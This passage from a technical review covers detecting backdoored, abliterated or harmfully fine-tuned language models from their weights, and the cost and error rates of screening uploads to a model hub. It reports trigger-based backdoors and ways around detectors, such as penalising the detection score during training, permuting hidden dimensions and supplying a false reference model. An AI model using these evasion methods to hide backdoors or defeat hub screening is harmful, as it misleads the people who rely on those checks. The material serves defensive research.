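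The most serious challenge to Ponkshe and colleagues comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, excluded the weights that ordinary tasks also need, and set the remaining top-ranked weights to zero. They zeroed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under strong attacks, and most benchmark scores held up. Zeroing weights found using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

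The separation was clearer in aligned models than in their base models, which suggests that alignment training helps create it. But the separation is incomplete. The edited models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, and a little harmful fine-tuning restored most of the lost behaviour.

Fixing a chosen set of weights at zero also confines the model to a linear subspace, so this result counts against the broad claim that no linear subspace can separate harmful behaviour from useful abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace among the leading singular directions of updates. A few tens of thousands of scattered weights need not align with any of those directions, so an analysis based on singular vectors could miss them.

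## Backdoored fine-tunes

A model hub could test a backdoored model on thousands of harmful requests and find nothing wrong if none of them contained the trigger, but the backdoor would still be in the weights. Several studies have detected planted backdoors from the weight update alone, some without error, but mostly in small models and for the kinds of backdoor the researchers were looking for. Singular values alone were enough to detect a backdoor only in some LoRA adapters. In other cases, the evidence came from the directions of the update or from its effect on particular words.

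A small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a model. After Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones, the adapter let through every test injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples. Other RFC citations worked 96% of the time, but similar citations of other standards worked only 17% of the time. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to try something close to the trigger, though not its exact wording.

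### Directions from the weights, alarms from the activations

*Watch the Weights* combines a step that needs only the weights with one that runs the model. In the first step, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the predecessor's weights from the model's. In every layer, they take the updates to the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the internal state that layers pass along) and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each. In the second step, the model processes ordinary conversations while a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. The monitor flags any later input in which even one token's cosine falls outside a recorded range.

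The directions alone do not show whether a model has a backdoor, because every fine-tune yields the same number of them. The monitor also classifies prompts rather than models, so its false positive rate is measured on harmless prompts and does not measure how often a hub would flag harmless fine-tunes.

A trigger that recurs throughout the training data plausibly produces a strong direction. If a layer's input v were the same at every training step, the changes to its weight matrix would add up to −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ, where η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient at the layer's output. This sum has rank one. In real poisoned examples, the text around the trigger varies, so this holds only approximately.

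After n − 1 harmless inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given range and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t ranges the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For Llama-2-7B, the monitor covers 29 of the 32 layers with 40 directions each and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, so t is 2,320. With about 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is roughly 10%. The measured rates were far lower, probably because an unusual input tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

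The table shows the results, all on versions of Llama-2-7B. Some triggered prompts raise an alarm before the model starts to answer, and others only after it has started.

| Training method | Checkpoints | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 4 | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any of several triggers | 1 | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
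| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 45 | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned preferences | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 93% to 100% across all these setups, but this range excludes the 67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in conversations. But when they repeated the training with invented trigger words, the final rate rose only to 70%, so common words cannot be the whole explanation. The rates also depend on how the researchers trained the models. An earlier batch of full fine-tunes, trained on less consistent data, had final detection rates of 56% to 99%.

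The reinforcement learning models are the hardest test because their updates also contain all the harmless preference training. In each of them, the monitor still caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts before the model answered. BEAT, a rival detector that only queries the model, caught at most 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. In one of the five models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a test on the largest singular value would not have picked it out.

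To audit a model before release, the auditor runs a large set of conversations and reads those with the most extreme cosines. On Qwen2.5-7B, this revealed an undocumented tendency to use emoji. But the audit cannot find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. An attacker could also reorder the model's hidden dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless, although the resulting enormous update would itself be suspicious.

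### Singular values of backdoored adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detect backdoors without running the model at all. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. It examines the rank-16 updates to the query, key, value and attention-output matrices of a single layer, the 21st, and calculates five numbers for each:

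- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of those shares
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Kurtosis is the only one of these statistics that the singular values do not determine. The matrix with rows (2, 0), (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (1, −1), (1, −1) both have singular values 2 and 0, but the first has a kurtosis of 2.3 and the second has a kurtosis of 1.

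Each base model had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration and another 50 of each for testing. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly. With 50 clean test adapters per base model, a false positive rate of up to 7% would still be compatible with that result.

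The clean adapters make the task easier than screening adapters on a model hub. The calibration adapters were trained on eight public datasets, including Alpaca, school maths problems and film reviews. The clean test adapters were trained on four of the same eight with new seeds, so the detector was never tested on an unfamiliar harmless task. The benchmark's description also does not name the ordinary data used to train the poisoned adapters, so a difference in data could have helped the detector. Bulut (2026) raises a related objection in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, which is that the clean models used for such detectors do ordinary tasks, and none has learned a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A harmless adapter that adds a fixed signature to certain emails would be a fairer test.

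When each number was used alone, the AUROCs averaged over the four matrices were 0.57 to 0.65 for the two measures of size and 0.75 to 0.83 for the two measures of concentration. The shape of the spectrum therefore carries information. But on Llama, kurtosis reached 0.98, well above any of the purely spectral numbers. Nobody has tested the detector without kurtosis, so its perfect result does not show that singular values are sufficient.

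In Llama adapters, the singular vectors could also reveal the backdoor's output, "HACKED". Every token in the vocabulary was ranked by how well it matched the strongest output direction of the attention-output update, and the top 20 were searched for "HACKED". With 5% poisoned examples, the first token matching "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such token, although the detector still caught those adapters.

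Lelle provides a stricter control, because the clean and poisoned adapters learned the same task with the same settings. The statistic is the standard deviation, across all matrices, of the Frobenius norm of each matrix's update, adjusted for matrix size. At 1.5 billion parameters, it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70, because the random seed affected the norms more than the poisoning did. That comparison had only four clean adapters, so the 0.65 is a rough estimate.

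The threshold set on rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. A hub can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and calibrate for each rank, but it would also need clean and poisoned examples for every base model. On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation was nearly useless (0.56), while the average norm perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in a set of six.

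### Language models as readers of weights

A language model could in principle examine an update without labelled examples of backdoors. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a frontier language model the weights of fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M and a sandbox for running its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it caught only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones, though it raised no false alarms on 21 clean ones. It often detected that the fine-tune had changed the output, but did not report a backdoor unless it could also identify the trigger.

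The later study replaced this open-ended analysis with a one-page summary. Bulut trained the same small model to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" in the prompt made the code contact a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A fixed script compared each fine-tune with its base model and wrote two tables:

- **Directions.** The script takes the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update, along with the most-changed neurons, and lists the tokens that align best with them.
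- **Answer tokens.** The script feeds 115 tokens from example answers, one at a time, through the last feed-forward block with the old weights and the new ones. It lists the tokens whose scores rise most.

GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short brief on the update's intended changes. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 4.1%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged one.

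The decisive evidence was usually a row showing that the update raises "invalid" at the token "test". This evidence does not come from the singular values, which the page leaves out, or mainly from the singular vectors. The 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of a typical feed-forward update, and in development they showed both words in just 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut's LoRA adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the answer-token table was empty. Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters using the directions table alone. The size of the anomaly did not identify the backdoor either. In the paper's example, the "test" row had an anomaly score of 9.9, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean fine-tunes.

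Bulut found little measurable benefit from the language model itself. A short script that looks for new words in host names also flagged 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. A small trained classifier also flagged 40 when Bulut set its threshold to match Astra's false positive rate.

Running the model worked better still. Bulut compared the next-token probabilities of the base model and the fine-tune on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger. Astra used a page of those differences to flag 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. Even without the trigger, this backdoor slightly raised the probability of "invalid" when the model still wrote the right address. A behavioural test based only on the final text would miss that change.

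The method also works on only a narrow range of backdoors. Astra flagged 14 of 16 backdoors that redirected to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models with those changes.

### Raw weights without code

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as text, with no way to run code, and asked which one had learned to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was added in further training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right 17% of the time.

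The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers trained the poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two differed everywhere. In every run, Astra pointed to a few rare tokens whose embeddings looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. It interpreted these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that produced ordinary words would not leave this trace. All 10 runs also used the same pair of models, so they show how consistently Astra succeeds on that pair, not how often it would succeed on others.

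Astra had more difficulty with adapters. It distinguished adapters that made a model lie or run scams from harmless ones in 23 of 32 runs. With backdoored adapters, it was right in 13 of 32 runs at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at another, about the same as guessing. It never identified a trigger or described what a backdoor did.

Zeng and colleagues tested larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and planted the backdoors by editing a few neurons. Bulut reports that GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, Claude flagged only 2, and Astra flagged only 1 but gave no verdict on the other 102. Both AIs could also run the checkpoints, so these rates do not measure detection from weights alone.

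### Finding the trigger itself

Bulut's page can show what a backdoor writes but not what triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to recover part of the trigger by measuring how strongly the update to the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this raw score is nearly useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model have a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes.

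The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For example, in a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method runs the trusted base model once and never runs the suspect model.

The detection method seems to pick up a by-product of the backdoor. Restoring every weight it examines to its original value left the attack working 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore remove the trace without losing the backdoor, and the same paper demonstrates this by adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The method missed the backdoor in every model trained this way, while the attack still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

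### Model size, references and the source of the signal

The studies differ in almost every respect, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Parameters | Needed besides the suspect | Runs the suspect | Main signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | 7 billion | Predecessor, ordinary conversations | Yes | Singular vectors matched with activations |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 2–3 billion | 500 labelled adapters per base model | No | Singular values and kurtosis |
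| Lelle | 1–7 billion | Labelled adapters per base model | No | Sizes of the updates |
| Bulut | 0.27 and 1 billion | Base model, clean fine-tunes, a brief | No text | Effect on answer tokens |
| Goworek and colleagues | 0.19 billion | A clean counterpart | No | Embeddings of rare tokens |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | About 0.36 billion | Base model, clean fine-tunes | No | Effect on each input token |

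The evidence is mixed on whether weights-only detection fails as models grow. Lelle's results weakened from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and TrojAI, a large US research programme on such attacks, also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models. But when Bulut repeated the experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters, the row that revealed the redirect stood out about twice as far as before, and Astra flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones. Detection may depend on the statistic as much as on model size, because a total norm mixes the backdoor with everything else that training changed, while a test on one word can exclude most of those other changes.

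All six methods compare the suspect model with something trusted, and their results depend heavily on what that is. In Bulut's pilot, using a clean counterpart, trained on the same task without the poison, raised detections from 2 of 17 to 17 of 17. A hub will almost never have such a counterpart. It can often obtain the base model, and it could make its own clean fine-tunes, but Bulut tested only clean fine-tunes made with the same settings as the suspect models.

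TRACE, which compares whole updates by direction, detected backdoored fine-tunes less accurately than openly harmful ones. Bulut reports that its AUROC on backdoors averaged 0.72, and only when its references included backdoored fine-tunes.

Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain two-layer networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. Their proof does not cover backdoors planted by training a language model on poisoned examples, and such backdoors may be easier to find.

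## Screening a model hub by weights alone

A weight test could help a model hub decide which uploads to run through a safety benchmark first, but it could not replace the benchmark. If 2% of uploads were degraded, about seven of every eight flagged models would be false positives at the error rates measured on public checkpoints. The test also works only if the hub subtracts the weights of the right reference model, and even an official release page can list the wrong one.

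### Labelled and unlabelled uploads

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (after a tool that removes refusals), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that malware researchers at malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories in November. The number of tagged models is about 0.2% of that total.

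Hugging Face can find these models by searching for their tags, so it doesn't need a detector for them. It also may not want to remove them. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but people also remove refusals for other reasons. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader stayed up, and Stokel-Walker got no explanation from the company.

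A weight test would therefore be most useful for uploads without such a label. Some creators may be hiding what they did, but others may not know that their fine-tune weakened refusals. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals so often that accidental damage could easily be more common than deliberate damage.

The detection rates in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* come from models whose creators openly called them abliterated or uncensored, and the test may well perform worse on unlabelled models. Accidental damage need not leave the rank-one mark that weight energy measures. Hurtado reports that weight energy stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models even as they became uncensored, but gives no values. By contrast, Altaf's full fine-tunes on ordinary data would score very low.

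Scanning every upload for malicious code is already routine. By May 2026 the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). A weight test would have to run alongside such scans. The five "uncensored" models that malspark reported in November carried attacks on their users in parts of the file outside the weight matrices, so their singular values would not have revealed the attacks.

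### The steps of an audit

A hub that wanted to screen uploads by their weights would have to do the following:

1. Identify the family of models that the upload comes from.
2. Obtain a trusted copy of its exact parent.
3. Check that the two files contain the same matrices, with matching names, shapes and number formats.
4. Subtract the parent's weights to get the update.
5. Score the update.
6. Run the flagged models on harmful requests, and have a person review the results.

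The third step detects uploads with compressed weights, renamed matrices or an enlarged vocabulary. It also checks the numerical precision of the stored weights, because rounding to bf16 can erase much of a small update.

In the fifth step, no single score covers every kind of damage. Weight energy is suited to detecting abliteration, and TRACE is suited to detecting harmful fine-tuning, but TRACE requires banks of reference fine-tunes for every base model. When Bao and colleagues applied their original TRACE banks to backdoored models, the AUROC was 0.23, which means the backdoored models usually scored as less harmful than the clean ones.

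In Hurtado's version of the last step, the reviewer sees the weight score and the activation score separately, which makes false alarms easier to dismiss. A false positive then leads to a review but does not block a release. With weights alone, the reviewer has only the weight score. Backdoors need a different follow-up because a backdoored model can pass an ordinary safety benchmark, which would lead the hub to dismiss a correct flag.

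### Finding the family

Uploaders often name the parent model, but a hub can't rely on that. The spectrum of the full weights reveals little about alignment, but it is much more useful for identifying the parent because fine-tuning barely changes it. The layer profile in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* usually identifies the right base model.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, a lineage test that also works when someone has rewritten the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Attention uses the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices. Different matrices can have the same product, so the individual matrices can change while the model behaves exactly as before. GhostSpec therefore computes the singular values of the two products instead of those of the individual matrices.

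For each layer, the method uses the effective rank to choose how many of the largest singular values to keep, rescales those values to lie between 0 and 1, and averages the squared differences between the two models. If one model has more layers than the other, the method matches them up. The result is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs of models built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, including fine-tunes, merges, pruned models and expanded ones. The better of the method's two versions reached an F1 score of 0.987, which works out to one mistake. F1 combines the share of related pairs found with the share of pairs labeled related that actually are. The researchers chose the threshold on the same 55 pairs, however, so the F1 score looks better than it would on new models. The method gave two rewritten copies of Llama-2-7B similarity scores of 0.98, while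 another method that compares the weights more directly gave them 0.60 and 0.39.

GhostSpec did much worse in a retest by Zhang and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method. It gave Llama-2-7B a similarity of 0.91 to the unrelated OpenLLaMA-7B but only 0.80 to a real descendant, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. It scored a model trained with reinforcement learning at 0.46 against its parent. The signature they proposed got these three cases right, but a single threshold would be hard to set for it too, because it scored Llama-2-7B and the separately pretrained LLaMA-7B at 0.92, higher than the 0.80 to 0.87 between a merged model and its source models.

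Neither method is meant to identify a model's exact parent within a family. Both groups examined Pangu-Pro-MoE, a model whose origins were in dispute. GhostSpec measured its similarity as 0.93 to Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 to OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues treat this as a possible link to the Qwen family that needs more evidence. Even if the link is real, the scores are too close to determine which of the two models to subtract.

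### Finding the exact reference

Once a hub has a shortlist, it can compare the stored weights entry by entry. Altaf did this before measuring any released pair. The cosine between the two sets of weights was at least 0.99 for all seven base and instruct pairs. It was only 0.20 to 0.60 for the code and maths specialists, which had much more additional training, but this is still above the near-zero cosine of unrelated models.

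The check found a mismatch in OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints. The released SFT checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of the base model across all 112 matrices. The two do not share a random initialisation. The real parent seems to be the final checkpoint of the third of three mid-training runs, stored on another branch of the same repository, which has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT checkpoint. The model card does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf did not confirm the cause with the developers.

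The spectrum of the update would not have exposed the error. The difference between the two unrelated checkpoints had a stable rank of 0.077 as a fraction of the maximum rank, almost the same as the real SFT update (0.080) and far below noise (0.336). The size of the difference would have been a better clue. If two unrelated matrices have equal energy and a cosine of zero, their difference has twice that energy, so its size is about 141% (√2 times) that of either matrix. The real SFT update was 9.8%. But size alone is not a safe check, since the real update of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 156%.

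A wrong reference model does less harm if it is closely related to the right one. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base instead of the chat model it came from, weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The abliteration still dominated the update, even though the update now also included all of Qwen's post-training.

That result may not carry over to other models. A typical abliteration edit is about 1.6% of the size of the weights, while Altaf measured an 8.4% change from post-training in Qwen3-8B. At those sizes, the edit would account for only about 3% of the combined energy of the two changes. To account for 77%, it would have to be nearly twice as large as the post-training update. Either the refusal direction has unusually high energy in the matrices Hurtado examined, or post-training changed those matrices unusually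 little. A hub should therefore try every plausible parent and use the one that leaves the smallest update.

This screening assumes that the hub subtracts the correct reference weights. An uploader who can choose the reference can make a degraded model look harmless without training it. Rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour can also make the subtraction meaningless. GhostSpec may still identify the model's family, but the hub would have to undo the rewrite before computing the update.

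Hurtado recommends that platforms reject references supplied by uploaders and accept only checkpoints that the publisher has signed or whose training history secure hardware can verify. The publisher signs a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Hubs already host most official open-weight releases, so they could record the hash of each one on the day it appears. As a further safeguard, the hub could run the same audit on the reference, though Hurtado has not tested this.

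### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues timed the computation of a spectral signature for Llama-2-7B on one data-centre graphics card. They compared it with EmbedLLM and LLMDNA, which summarise what a model can do by running it on a set of inputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning. It reports the time for another one-off decomposition, but of matrices built from the model's activations instead of its weights. The last row of the table is the small behavioural test that Messenger ran on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

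| Task | Time per model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature of the weights | 5.6 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Decomposition of activation matrices | 18 minutes | *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* |
| EmbedLLM summary | 44 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| LLMDNA summary | 90 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answers to 20 harmful prompts | 2–3 minutes | Messenger |

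Computing the signature takes far less time than the two methods that run the model, but neither of those methods is a safety benchmark. The quickest task in the table is asking the model harmful questions. At Messenger's pace, a 330-request benchmark such as HEx-PHI would take 33 to 50 minutes, or less if the hub processed many requests at once.

Weight energy should take much less computation than a full signature. In Llama-2-7B it uses about two dozen of the 224 main matrices, and it requires only the largest singular value of each update and the total energy. A program can find the largest singular value by multiplying a random vector by ΔW, then by its transpose, and repeating. Each round increases the strongest direction's size relative to the next by a factor of (s₁/s₂)², so an update dominated by one direction takes only a few rounds. One round on a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes about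 34 million multiplications, whereas finding all the singular values takes at least tens of billions. The calculation should take seconds once the files are in place.

Downloading a checkpoint can take longer than scoring it. Hurtado had to download the full weights of every checkpoint before scoring it, whereas a hub already has the files.

The weight test needs less memory than running the model because it can process one matrix at a time. The largest of the main matrices in Llama-2-7B has 45 million entries, or 180 megabytes at 32 bits each. The candidate's matrix, the reference's matrix and their difference fit in about 540 megabytes, while running the model at 16 bits takes more than 13 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would fill about 2 terabytes and need a cluster to run, but a single machine could still subtract the reference's matrices from the candidate's one at a time.

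A large company could afford to compute even full signatures for a whole hub. If all 3.27 million repositories held models the size of Llama-2-7B, the work would take 100 graphics cards about four months. Many repositories hold smaller models or no language model, although some hold much larger models.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads and 2% of them, or 200, are degraded. Weight energy detected 72% of uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones in model families left out of the calibration. At those rates, the hub would correctly flag 144 models, miss 56 and wrongly flag 1,078 of the 9,800 harmless uploads, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

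In general, if a share p of uploads is degraded, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the share of flags that are right is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

The table keeps p at 2% and d at 72% and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,078 | 12% |
| 5% | 490 | 23% |
| 1.5% | 147 | 49% |
| 1% | 98 | 60% |
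| 0.1% | 10 | 94% |

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5% for half the flags to be correct. A hub would need a rate closer to 0.1% to label or remove models automatically. It would also have to keep the detection rate at 72% while tightening the threshold, which is unlikely.

The measured rates are also very uncertain. Hurtado's 95% intervals run from 60% to 82% for detection and from 3% to 22% for false positives. At the favourable ends of both intervals, 36% of the flags would be correct, and at the unfavourable ends only 5%. Even zero false alarms among the study's 37 harmless models would have been compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 8%, so the study could not have established a rate as low as 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence, a hub would need to test about 200 harmless models without a false alarm, and to rule out a rate above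 0.1% it would need about 3,000.

The 2% is only an illustration. If the hub counted every fine-tune with slightly weakened refusals, the share could be much higher, but weight energy would probably detect a smaller fraction of them.

Even if most flags are wrong, they can save work when the hub uses them only to choose which models to test. The 1,222 flagged models would include 144 degraded ones, six times as many as a random sample of the same size. Suppose a full benchmark takes 40 minutes per model. Testing all 10,000 uploads would take about 6,700 hours, while testing only the flagged ones would take about 800, plus a little for the weight test. The hub would save nearly nine-tenths of the work but miss 28% of the degraded models.

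But the hub could also ask every model 20 harmful questions, which would take about 400 hours at Messenger's pace. That would probably expose most models that no longer refuse, including fine-tuned ones like DarkIdol that a weight-energy test might miss. For models of this size, a short behavioural test looks like the better first filter. A weight test is easier to justify for models too large to run cheaply, and for backdoors that no ordinary prompt would trigger.

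### Merges, compressed models and missing parents

Merging models can cause both false alarms and misses. If someone averages an abliterated model with its original, the update from the original is half the abliteration edit. This update still has rank one, so its weight energy is 1 and the test flags the model, although it may have kept many of its refusals. If someone instead averages the abliterated model with a fine-tune whose diffuse update is 5% of the size of the weights, a typical abliteration edit would hold only about 9% of the energy, and the test would miss it.

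Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, can hide an edit among rounding errors. The hub could still look for a singular value above the noise edge of these errors, but it would need to know the compression method to set that edge. If the uncompressed parent is on the same hub, it may be simpler to compress the parent with the same tool and settings and check whether the result matches the upload. If it does, the compressed copy needs no separate audit.

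For some models, the ancestor is known but the update can't be computed by directly subtracting its weights. GhostSpec gave Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B, a similarity of 0.89 to the original. Because the pruned model's matrices are smaller, the hub would first have to work out which rows and columns were kept.

Other models have no public parent, because their developer never released the base model or has since deleted it. If the developer released only an aligned version, the hub can use that version as the reference for any model that others make from it. To audit the aligned version itself, the hub would have to run it, because there would be no base weights to subtract.
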